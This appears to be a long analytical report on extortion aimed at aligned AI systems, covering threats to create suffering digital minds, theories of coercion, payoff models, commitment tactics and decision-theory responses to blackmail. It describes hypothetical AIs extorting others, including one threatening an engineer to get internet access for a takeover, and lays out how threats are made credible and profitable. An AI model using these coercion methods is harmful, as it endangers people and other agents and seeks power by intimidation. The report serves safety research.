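# When Threatening an Aligned AI Could Pay: Blackmail, Commitment and Suffering Risk

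## What a threat against an aligned AI is, and how it could lead to suffering

A threat is a statement by one agent, the threatener, that it will make another, the target, worse off unless the target meets a demand. Robbers, states and parents all make threats, and strategists and philosophers have studied them for decades. In a newer and stranger case, the target is an artificial intelligence that cares about suffering, and the threatener does not care about it at all.

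Suppose a powerful AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its human principals value, including the avoidance of suffering. A second actor, perhaps another AI or a group of people, has a lot of computing power and goals that give suffering no weight. It threatens to use this computing power to run a vast number of digital minds in agony unless the aligned AI hands over a tenth of its resources. It makes the threat only to get the resources, knowing that the aligned AI would give up a great deal to keep those minds from existing.

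Nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent extreme suffering, says in its *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that some theories of consciousness allow for this, but that the matter is controversial. But the threat could take other forms. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann imagines an AI that controls economic resources and infers what people want from their behaviour. A second AI trying to extort it could look for the most effective way to violate those wants, such as killing people.

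If the aligned AI gives in, it loses resources and the threatener grows stronger, but the minds are never created. If it refuses, the threatener may back down or may carry out the threat, and the suffering occurs only if the threat is carried out. Baumann separates the loss from giving in from the loss from an executed threat. This distinction is worth keeping throughout, because a measure that prevents one loss may do nothing about the other.

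### Suffering as a means

The Center on Long-Term Risk takes its definition of suffering risks, or s-risks, from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who in 2016 described them as “risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts”. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sets the threshold several orders of magnitude above all current suffering, so even factory farming, which kills about 70 billion land animals a year by the Center's figures, does not reach it.

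Baumann sorts these risks by cause. Some would be by-products, where an efficient way to reach a goal happens to hurt enormous numbers of beings. Some would be natural, like the suffering of wild animals. He calls the rest agential, because an agent causes the harm on purpose, as in sadism, hatred between groups, or vengeance. He also includes threats, made in an escalating war, to bring about the worst possible outcome.

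An AI that makes threats need not enjoy suffering or hate anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AIs that fail to reach a compromise may create something terrible as a tactic, even if none of them wants it for its own sake and all of them may end up worse off. This widens the set of actors to worry about, because most goals that an AI could have are indifferent to suffering. An indifferent AI would ordinarily have no reason to cause suffering on purpose, but it gains one when someone else would make concessions to prevent it.

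*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), an article on how AI systems can help or wrong people, points out that a threat works only when it endangers something the target values. An AI that wanted only to compute more digits of pi would not give up a single processor to spare a billion minds from suffering. An aligned AI would care about those minds, but whether alignment itself therefore invites danger depends a good deal on how the AI would respond to threats.

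### Where the worry came from

People studied coercion by threats long before they worried about AI. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Thomas Schelling from 1960 and the strategist Daniel Ellsberg from 1968. Philosophers took up coercion in earnest at about the same time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as one reason.

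The connection with suffering risk came decades later. Althaus and Gloor's essay appeared in 2016, and in 2017 Baumann called threats an important form of agential s-risk. In his essay, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, he also proposed a remedy, which is to give the AI a harmless extra goal for threats to target. He credits Caspar Oesterheld with first raising the idea.

Broader research on AI risk has since taken up milder forms of the problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion among the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Their examples include the release of private information uncovered by AI surveillance and attacks that cripple a system acting for someone. They warn that if offensive cyber capabilities grow and defences do not keep pace, such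 conflict could take fewer resources, become more widespread and perhaps be harder to detect.

Little has been written about the extreme version, and there are no observed cases of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself lists the lack of direct evidence among the reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. Any argument for worrying therefore has to rest on how threats work in general and on whether an aligned AI would be an unusually good target.

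### Telling a threat from an offer

Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If he pays, he has $9,000 left and she has $11,000. If he refuses and she presses it, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If he refuses and she does nothing, each keeps $10,000. Bob's money can stand for whatever an aligned AI cares about.

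Most modern philosophy of coercion starts from an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, and with Alice and Bob filled in, she coerces him if and only if the following all hold:

- Alice aims to keep Bob from choosing to do something (hold on to the $1,000).
- She communicates a claim to him.
- Her claim indicates that if he holds on to the money, she will bring about a consequence that makes doing so less desirable to him than paying.
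- Bob finds the claim credible.
- Bob pays.
- Part of his reason for paying is to make it less likely that she presses the button.

On this account, there is no coercion unless Bob pays. That definition suits a court deciding whether to blame Bob for what he did under pressure, but it suits the study of suffering risk badly, because the suffering happens when the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a rival view on which coercion is a technique for controlling people, whether or not it works. The rival view is better for this report's purpose, and "threat" is a safer term than "coercion" because the word doesn't imply success.

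A threat can also be hard to tell from an offer. Alice, like a shopkeeper, says that what happens next depends on whether the other person pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug, so the wording alone doesn't settle which it is. The test is to compare the outcome the target likes less with what would have happened without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline. A robber is making a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt. A holiday salesman is making an offer because a customer who declines goes without the holiday, as she would have anyway. Alice's message is a threat because Bob would have had $10,000 if she had made no demand, and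 he will have nothing if he refuses and she keeps her word.

Retaliation, as Baumann uses the word, is instead harm that depends on the other side first doing something harmful or uncooperative. If Bob also had a button and promised to press it only if Alice pressed hers, he would be promising retaliation. Alice's threat doesn't count as retaliation, even if she calls Bob's refusal uncooperative, because his refusal leaves her with the $10,000 she would have had anyway.

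Ordinary conflict doesn't require a conditional announcement. If Alice could seize the $1,000 herself, Bob would have no decision to make. Kiener calls this physical coercion, as opposed to coercion that works through the victim's will. A war between AI systems could also cause suffering through direct force, and a policy for responding to threats would do little to stop it.

### Which baseline

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Words like "normal" and "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and these can differ. In his best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. He is offering an improvement if the baseline is what usually happens, but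 threatening a beating if the baseline is what ought to happen.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of his cases, in which a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 a dose demands that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. In that case, the usual course of events takes precedence over the moral baseline. But an AI could not safely rely on preference in general. A later philosopher, Michael Gorr, wanted preferences to decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard the power company coerces them whenever it threatens to cut off people who do not pay.

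Baumann's definition is simpler. He calls the baseline the default option and tentatively suggests that it is what an agent would have done if it were only maximising its own utility. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to leave one side worse off. Alice is clearly an extortionist under this definition, because pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so by default she wouldn't press it.

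Laws that punish people for failing to rescue someone are harder to classify. A pure egoist would by default walk past a drowning stranger and keep his money. The law makes him help or face a penalty, which is worse than his default, and Baumann concedes that this is technically extortion. He thinks people accept such laws because the average person gains from them, and says they could also be seen as trade. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as the standard work, counts a proposal as a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be. By that definition the law may not be a threat, since someone who lets a stranger drown arguably ought to pay. An AI that refused everything Baumann's definition counts as extortion would also refuse to let legal penalties deter it, and few people would want to build such an AI.

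A moral baseline groups together demands that a policy of refusing threats would affect differently. Suppose two actors each say they will run simulations full of suffering creatures unless the aligned AI pays them. The first wants the data and would run the simulations whether or not anyone objected. (The Center on Long-Term Risk lists research of this kind as a possible source of s-risks.) The second has no use for the data and chose the simulations only because the aligned AI hates them. By a moral baseline both are making threats, since nobody ought to create such minds. But a known policy of refusal would remove the second actor's only reason to build the simulations, while the first would still build them. Paying the first is a trade, though a distasteful one. Baumann points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain does not encourage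 others to harm you.

This favours a predictive baseline, meaning what would have happened if the other side had made no demand. The AI has to consider what the actor would have done with no prospect of payment, rather than what it had usually done. Otherwise an extortionist could set the baseline by running the simulations for a year and then "offering" to stop. Even with this correction, Nozick's slave owner, who beats his slave for no reason, counts as making an offer rather than a threat. That is an ugly result, tolerable only because the question here is so narrow. Kiener reports that some theorists see no single concept of coercion behind questions of blame, consent and wrongful interference, and whether payment will encourage more demands is a further question.

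### Why the AI has to recognise threats

A policy of refusing threats depends on how well the AI can tell threats from offers, and it could mistake either for the other. An ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), includes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, which uses the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. An AI that took last month's price as its baseline would see the increase as extortion and refuse a deal that still benefited it. If an AI instead accepted a year of simulated suffering as normal, it would mistake an extortionist's threat for an offer and accept it.

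Baumann considers the line between threats and mutually beneficial trade quite difficult to draw, and suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem for preventing the worst outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues have built a detection step into language-model agents. In one of their methods, the agent is first prompted to judge whether a scenario contains a threat of a particular kind, and a later prompt has it choose a response. The wording of a message may not be enough to identify a threat, as their opening example shows. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. If she would otherwise have had no interest in such advertisements, this is extortion. But a competitor who had already planned the campaign, and was willing to drop it if Bob left, could send the same message.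 To distinguish the two cases, the agent would have to know something about Alice's business, and she has a strong incentive to mislead it.

### Expected value, commitment and credibility

Once Bob has recognised the threat, the usual way to decide how seriously to take it is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will press the button after a refusal, refusing costs him $500 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she wants. At 20% it costs him $2,000, so paying looks better. The two are equal at 10%. For an aligned AI the result can be alarming, because the harm may be so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs an enormous payment. The calculation also counts only the current demand, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for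 $10,000 may cost far more than that if others hear of it and make demands of their own.

A threat's credibility is the degree to which the other side believes it will be carried out (a refusal can be credible or not in the same way). Alice's threat is hard to believe because, once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. Baumann gives the example of an AI that wants to take over the world. It demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over by other means. But after a takeover it would have no further reason to harm him, so it is unclear why he should believe the threat.

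One answer is reputation, since a threatener who follows through will find the next target easier to convince. Another is commitment, which means binding oneself by restricting one's later choices. Alice could rig the button to go off at noon unless $1,000 had arrived, and her reluctance to lose $500 would then no longer matter. If she does this before Bob has made any move, it is a precommitment. Baumann mentions that a threatener can also show resolve by carrying out part of the threat, although this fails when the threat concerns the distant future. Targets can commit themselves too. Bob might announce publicly that he never pays, so that paying would damage his reputation as well as lose him the money.

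AI systems might become much better at this than people are, if they can simulate one another faithfully or read one another's source code. It is unclear whether that would help the threatener or the target. Alice might foresee that Bob would refuse, and leave him alone. Baumann finds it just as plausible that Alice would visibly bind herself to press the button and that Bob, foreseeing this, would give in. He sees no obvious solution even when each side can predict the other perfectly.

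## Working out whether a threat pays

The encounter between Alice and Bob has at most three moves. Alice threatens Bob or leaves him alone. If she threatens him, he gives in or refuses, and if he refuses, she presses the button or doesn't. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the same game tree and sets three conditions on the outcomes for extortion. The threatener must like the target's surrender best, the target must prefer being left alone to surrendering, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than dropping it. Alice's threat meets all three.

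Six quantities are enough for a first estimate of whether she should bother:

- g is what the threatener gains if the target gives in ($1,000).
- d is what giving in costs the target (also $1,000).
- c is what it costs the threatener to execute the threat ($500).
- h is the harm that an executed threat does to the target ($10,000).
- p is the chance that the target gives in.
- q is the chance that the threatener executes a threat that the target has refused.

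Here g and d are equal because the same $1,000 changes hands, but they can differ. For example, someone who hands over a copy of a secret recipe may lose much less than the other side gains.

If Alice threatens, she gains g with probability p. With probability 1 − p Bob refuses, and she then pays c with probability q. So the threat is better than doing nothing if

p × g > (1 − p) × q × c

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

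p > qc / (g + qc)

If Alice is certain to press the button after a refusal, q is 1 and the threshold is 500/1,500, so the threat pays if Bob's chance of giving in is above one in three. Bob loses q × h on average by refusing and d by paying. If he considers only this one demand, he gives in when qh > d. His threshold for q is therefore d/h, which is the 10% from the earlier example.

In Bob's calculation, q is how likely he thinks Alice is to carry out the threat if he refuses, while in Alice's it is how likely she really is to do so. If she is bluffing, her q is zero and in this model she loses nothing when Bob refuses, so any chance of being paid makes the threat worthwhile. That gives Bob a good reason to doubt her.

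Alice's profit is also different from the probability that the button gets pressed, which is (1 − p) × q. That probability is the important number for anyone worried about suffering. If Alice always follows through and Bob's chance of paying is just over one in three, her threat is barely profitable, but she carries it out almost two times out of three.

### Why execution is the weak point

Pressing the button after Bob refuses would only lose Alice money. If money is all she cares about and she will never again deal with Bob or anyone who has heard of him, she won't press it. Bob can foresee this, so he would refuse, and Alice can foresee his refusal, so she never makes the threat.

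Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, contrasts threats with promises. A promise burdens its maker if it succeeds, because he then has to deliver, whereas a threat burdens its maker if it fails, when carrying it out can no longer get him what he wanted.

People still give in to implausible threats. The columnist Tim Harford describes a case in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013). In December 1958 a woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter and passed the teller a note saying it was acid and she would throw it unless she got the money. Throwing it would only have lengthened her prison sentence, so the teller could probably have refused safely, but filled the bag with money. When police caught the woman at a second robbery, the glass contained tap water.

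Harford's first explanation is that the money belonged to the bank. This made d close to zero for the teller, so even a tiny q was enough. An AI that manages its owner's resources without counting their loss as a cost would be in the same position. His other explanation is that a grandmother who robs a bank has already given people some reason to doubt that she will act sensibly.

### How believable a threat has to be

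A threat can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out, as Bob's 10% threshold shows. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls this kind of threshold the critical risk. In his example of nuclear war, the Soviet Union can strike first or wait, and if it waits, the United States may strike. The critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which the two options look equally good to Soviet planners. It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, with both losses measured against peace. If we replace striking first with paying, and waiting with refusing, the fraction becomes d/h.

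Ellsberg worried that a low critical risk could make a first strike seem reasonable on highly ambiguous evidence of an attack, which any warning system produces from time to time. A target of extortion has a similar problem. If the threatened harm is a million times worse than meeting the demand, the critical risk is one in a million, and hardly any evidence could push a sensible estimate of the risk below that.

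Bob can raise his critical risk by making himself less vulnerable. If he moves half his money out of the button's reach, h falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to 20%. It is hard to see how an aligned AI could do the same for suffering, because a threatener could create new minds wherever it had the hardware.

### Making the threat believable

Ellsberg's lecture on extortion proper came from the same series. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, names four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear to be irrational. (Some threateners, he adds, really are irrational, and he gives Hitler as the example.)

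A threatener can bind itself in advance so that it no longer chooses whether to carry out the threat after a refusal. Slantchev says that the restriction must be observable and irreversible. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* is irreversible, but the Soviets have not told the Americans about it, so it deters nobody. Slantchev also warns that an automatic system sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes react to an innocent event. If the threat is to cause suffering, a machine could start creating minds in agony because it failed to register a payment.

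A forfeit instead makes backing down more expensive. Alice could give $600 to a friend who keeps it only if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. After a refusal, pressing costs her $500 and backing down costs her $600, so she presses. A reputation for following through has much the same effect if she plans to threaten other people and values the reputation at more than $500. Slantchev says this requires that the threatener care enough about the future, that the dealings be likely to go on for a long time, and that the reputation carry over to related matters. He considers all of these difficult to achieve. An AI that made a single threat for a decisive share of the world's resources might have nobody left to threaten afterwards, and so no reason to protect its reputation.

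Apparent irrationality has a mixed record. Slantchev says that President Nixon wanted the Soviets and the North Vietnamese to think he was out of control, but that this did not work. Anger may be more reliable. *Credible Threats* (2025) builds on the psychology of frustration, which people feel when something bad happens unexpectedly, and which leads to anger and aggression. Messages can change what people expect, and therefore what they later want to do. On this theory, someone who has made a demand and come to count on the money might punish a refusal even if doing so harms him too, in settings where the standard analysis predicts that the threat will have no effect. An AI might have no anger, but a goal of always keeping its word would also lead it to carry out a threat that harms its other interests.

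A threatener can lower the expected cost of carrying out a threat by creating a risk of disaster rather than a certainty. Slantchev takes this idea from Thomas Schelling, who called it a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose Alice connects her button to a die, so that after a refusal it goes off only on a six. Bob's expected loss from refusing is then $1,667, still more than the $1,000 she wants. Her own expected cost after a refusal falls from $500 to about $83, so the threat now pays if p is above one in thirteen.

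Alice still has to convince Bob that she will roll the die. Slantchev answers that a crisis produces risks that neither side fully controls, such as accidents and failures of communication. He also shows that threatening a risk of war instead of certain war may gain very little. In his example, a country threatening certain war would back down if it were more than 80% sure that its opponent was tough, and threatening only a risk of war raises that threshold to about 83%. Alice gains more because Bob's critical risk is so low.

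The remaining method is to carry out part of the threat. Slantchev describes a strategy of destroying one enemy city, repeating the demand, and then destroying another. The enemy's wish to save its remaining cities creates the pressure, so destroying them all at once would remove it. Similarly, Alice could spend $50 to burn $1,000 of Bob's money and then repeat her demand. He would still have $9,000 to protect, and her demand would look as reasonable as before. If the threat is to create suffering, this method would cause some of it even if the target eventually gave in.

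### Counterthreats

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, executing the threat costs her $2,500 and harms him by $11,000. (Baumann lets Bob go into debt.) With q at 1, her threat pays only if p exceeds 2,500/3,500, or five in seven, up from one in three without his button. Bob's critical risk falls slightly, from 10% to about 9%, because refusing now exposes him to a bigger loss. His button therefore protects him by deterring Alice, but leaves him slightly worse off if she threatens him anyway.

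Bob's threat to retaliate has the same weakness as Alice's threat. Once his money is gone, pressing his button costs him another $1,000 and recovers none of what he lost. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, which seems right, but Alice may not be sure that Bob would retaliate. If she puts the chance at one in four, her expected cost of carrying out her threat is $1,000, and p has to exceed only one half.

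Some victims can carry out a counterthreat without losing anything. InvestSMART cites the judge Richard Posner on blackmail over a secret. Once the secret is out, a victim who isn't a criminal himself has nothing to lose by going to the police, so the blackmailer should expect him to do it. An aligned AI would want counterthreats of this kind that target the threatener's resources and involve no suffering. But Baumann warns that other agents may be unable to tell preparations for retaliation from preparations for extortion, and that a willingness to retaliate can escalate a conflict.

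### Punishment, lost trade and other agents

A threat can also be costly to make, whether or not anyone executes it. If threatening costs Alice a fixed amount m, her condition becomes

p > (qc + m) / (g + qc)

With q at 1, a fine of $250 raises the threshold from one in three to one half. A fine of $1,000 raises it to certainty, so the threat can never make a profit. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann suggests that the law may be the main reason extortion is not more common today. He asks how punishment could remain effective in a world with powerful AI. This is a reasonable concern, because a fine deters a threatener only if someone can force them to pay it.

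Losing trade deters a threatener as a fine would. If Alice would have earned $300 by doing business with Bob, and the threat would end that, p has to exceed 53%. A target that is useful to others therefore has some protection. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions in a footnote that if making any threat involves some loss, threateners may make bigger threats and demand more.

Bystanders' reactions can make a threat more or less worthwhile. A mafia may gain respect by carrying out its threats, although Baumann expects the effect on a threatener's standing to be bad in most cases. Some bystanders may object only to a particular harm, while others object to extortion as such. An AI with unusual values would have to rely on the second group, because few others might care about the thing under threat. The suffering of digital minds could well be such a case.

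If several agents share the values under threat, they can punish the threatener together. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. If the ten coordinate perfectly, anyone who extorts one of them threatens only a tenth of the total wealth but still faces retaliation from all ten. Without that coordination, Alice can extort them one at a time. She could also threaten all ten at once, but then each has a reason to refuse and hope the others pay.

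Rival threateners could bid with ever larger threats to the same target. Baumann considers this especially dangerous because the target cannot meet every demand, which makes it more likely that some threats will be carried out. But he tentatively doubts that such an auction would work well, since giving in looks less attractive when more demands are waiting. The example with money may make this sound too reassuring, because Bob's $10,000 can be destroyed only once. If one threatener is sure to destroy it, Bob has no reason to pay the others. When the threat is suffering, the harm adds up because each threatener can create new minds, so giving in to any one of them still prevents something terrible.

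### Baumann's three conditions

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann reduces the payoffs to three ratios. The first, r₁, is the threatener's possible gain divided by its possible loss, or g/c. The second, r₂, is what the target loses by giving in divided by the further loss it avoids, or d/(h − d). The third, t, is the harm to the target divided by the threatener's possible loss, or h/c. In the example of Alice and Bob, r₁ = 2, r₂ = 1/9 and t = 20. He expects extortion to work well only if all three conditions hold: r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1.

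During the Cold War, for example, the threat "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you" would have scored well on the second and third ratios but failed on the first, because the other side could strike back.

Two of the conditions correspond to the thresholds above. If q = 1, r₁ is above 1 exactly when the threatener needs less than an even chance of success. r₂ is below 1 exactly when the target's critical risk is less than one half. Even odds are a natural rough cutoff, but nothing changes abruptly there.

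The third condition is more doubtful. Slantchev argues that, contrary to popular belief, a threat doesn't have to hurt the other side more than it hurts the threatener. In his simplified version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, war means a loss of 10 for the United States and 5 for the Soviet Union. The Soviets still back down, because they lose only 2 by doing so and they believe the Americans would fight rather than lose 15 by failing to respond. Each side chooses the smaller loss for itself, without comparing its losses with the other side's.

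Baumann's example for the third condition doesn't settle the matter. In it, Alice's button destroys all of her own money as well as Bob's, so t is 1, and Baumann says that the threat then lacks credibility. But this also reduces r₁ to 0.1, which is enough to explain the failure. The third condition is also harder to apply. The first two ratios each compare one agent's gains with its own losses, but t compares losses across two agents. There is no natural unit for comparing an AI's interest in digits of pi with another's concern about suffering, so t is meaningful only once someone has chosen a common measure. Resources can be that measure, with h as what the target would give up to prevent the harm and c as what the threatener would use up in causing it.

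Measured this way, t is useful when the threatener can choose the size of the threat. Suppose Alice still demands $1,000, and each dollar she spends destroys $20 of Bob's, however much she spends.

| Harm to Bob (h) | Cost to Alice (c) | Threat pays if p is above (q = 1) | Bob gives in if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $100 | 9% | 50% |
| $10,000 | $500 | 33% | 10% |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | 67% | 2.5% |

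A larger threat needs less credibility, but the threatener loses more by carrying it out if it fails. Baumann concludes from this trade-off that threateners would not necessarily make their threats as large as possible, but he leaves open exactly what size they would choose.

If Alice can also commit to a lottery, the trade-off disappears. The chance that she carries out the threat only needs to be just above Bob's critical risk, and in every row of the table that chance multiplied by her cost comes to $50. Her threshold is then 50/1,050, or about 5%, whatever the size of the threat. The threshold would be lower if harm were cheaper to inflict.

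### Why suffering could serve as leverage

A threatener that does not care about suffering might need to give up very little to cause it. It would use some computing resources and forgo whatever else it could have done with the hardware. An aligned AI might give up an enormous amount to prevent that suffering.

A threat that is cheap to carry out is dangerous even when hardly any targets give in. Suppose, with invented figures, that $500 of computing would create suffering that the AI would give up $1,000,000 to prevent, so that t is 2,000. If the threatener demands $1,000, the AI's critical risk is one in a thousand. Demanding $100,000 instead raises the critical risk to 10%, but the threat then pays if p is above roughly 0.5%, even if the threatener carries it out after every refusal. The threatener could threaten a hundred such targets, carry out the threat against the ninety-nine that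 refuse at a total cost of $49,500, and still profit from the one that pays.

A threat of suffering on the scale of an s-risk could fail to benefit the threatener, because carrying it out would take a great deal of hardware that most threateners would rather use for their own ends. Even if each mind cost little to run, the total cost after a refusal would be large, and the threatener would be strongly tempted to back down. Any forfeit or reputation meant to prevent that would have to be worth more than carrying out the threat would cost.

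A threatener that cared a little about suffering would also have less reason to make the threat. If it gives the harm one hundredth of the weight that the target does, each $100 of harm costs it at least $1, so t cannot exceed 100 however cheap computing becomes. Baumann suggests more generally, in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, that reducing the divergence between agents' values might make threats less attractive. Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer also lowers t, but may not lower it enough. If the AI thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the minds would feel anything, h falls to $100,000 and t to 200, which still favours the threatener.

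Proof may be the larger obstacle. The threatener has to show that it has the hardware, knows how to create suffering minds, and would really run them. It also has to show that it won't run them if the AI pays, which we have assumed so far. Let s be the chance that the threatener creates the suffering even after payment. Paying then makes sense only if (q − s) × h > d. Suppose q is 95%, s is 90%, and the harm is $1,000,000. Paying is then worth $50,000 to the AI, so it should refuse a demand for $100,000 even though the threat is almost certainly real. Computation is easy to hide and repeat, so it might be hard to show that s is low. An actor known to be ruthless may find this especially difficult.

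The target can also make itself less profitable to threaten. Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money, and that Alice's button would annul it and wipe his memory of it. She could hurt him badly but could not extort him, because he would have nothing she could take. An AI needs resources it can spend, so it can only partly protect itself this way. *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests checking whether an agent is under extortion before allowing it to transfer anything. Such a check would lower p without making the AI care less about the harm.

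### What the model leaves out

These calculations are simple arithmetic on made-up numbers. They assume that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money one has. Real agents may be averse to risk, and when both sides have a lot at stake, that aversion might deter threats that are profitable according to the formulas. The model also covers only a single demand and assumes that a threatener can commit itself. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists it as an open question whether even an advanced AI could do so.

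The model's biggest simplification is to treat p and q as given, even though each side chooses its move partly by predicting the other's. Baumann points out that if both could predict perfectly, there might never be a reason to execute a threat. A threatener that foresaw payment would not need to, and one that foresaw refusal would not make the threat. On this view, executed threats come from misjudgements, and the model doesn't estimate how often those happen. Bob can also influence p by deciding how he will respond before Alice threatens him. If she can find out what he has decided, he needs to keep p below one in three.

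## Choosing how to respond: give in, refuse, or give in sometimes

Before Alice says anything, Bob can adopt a policy of always giving in, always refusing, or giving in with some fixed probability, say 30%. Suppose Alice learns his policy and is certain to press the button if he refuses. Threatening him then earns her $1,000 if he always gives in and costs her $500 if he always refuses. If he gives in 30% of the time, threatening him costs her $50 on average, so this policy should also deter her.

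If she threatens him anyway, Bob loses $1,000 by always giving in, $10,000 by always refusing, and $7,300 on average by giving in 30% of the time. Always refusing discourages threats most but is the worst policy to have when a threat arrives, and this causes most of the disagreement about how to answer threats.

### Giving in

Giving in makes the most sense once a believable threat has arrived. Bob must then lose either $1,000 or $10,000, and he can no longer prevent the threat.

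If a target is known to always give in (p = 1), any threat with a positive gain is worth making, however much the threatener would lose by carrying it out. Pressing the button could cost Alice $9,000 and threatening Bob would still be worthwhile, because she would never have to press it. She could also demand more than $1,000, since a Bob who always takes the smaller loss would hand over anything up to $10,000. An AI that gave in to every believable threat of suffering could lose all its resources this way, to one threatener or several in succession.

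Two established theories of rational choice lead Bob to pay. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares acts by what they would cause. Under evidential decision theory, it compares them by what it should expect to happen if it learned it had chosen them. The theories disagree about some puzzles, but under either one the agent looks for the best act in the situation it is already in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a purely causal agent might make a poor threatener because it may be unable to commit to pressing the button after a refusal, in which case targets could perhaps ignore it.

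### Refusing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory partly because of cases like Bob's, in which the supposedly rational choice attracts blackmailers. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain that an agent following this theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical action would. The difference matters when someone has predicted the agent, because an accurate prediction has to match the function's output. Updateless decision theory gives much the same results by having the agent follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in.

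Functional decision theorists illustrate this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim, and a computer program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. Only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving her letter. Her predictions are perfect, and the victim has received the letter.

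A causal or evidential agent takes it as given that the program is running. It can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so it pays. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she knew it was safe to start the program.

A functional agent compares what happens if its decision function outputs "pay" in response to a letter with what happens if it outputs "refuse". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer, who predicts perfectly, foresees this, starts the program and collects $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she foresees that too and never starts the program, so no letter arrives and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore chooses to refuse, and would do so even with the letter in its hand.

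Causal and evidential agents can see the advantage of this. Before any letter arrived, either would spend money on a device that made it unable to pay blackmailers. A functional agent doesn't need the device, because it already acts the way it would have committed to act.

Paying could still be the better policy for the functional agent if the blackmailer misjudges its targets often enough. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so the functional agent pays. The cutoff is d/h, or 0.1%, the same fraction as the critical risk.

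Evidential agents are also vulnerable to a trick called XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor learns whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 after reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. He explains this rule in the letter. If she pays, she can conclude that her house has no termites, and an evidential agent pays for that reason. But paying can't change whether the house has termites, since that was settled before he wrote. This isn't a threat by the definition used here, because he will do nothing to her if she refuses. He can still collect money from every evidential agent whose house is termite-free.

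### When a threat comes anyway

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that a blackmailer knows of an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. An agent that follows functional decision theory still refuses, because agents who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz calls this insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, and paying the dollar is the only way left to avoid ruin.

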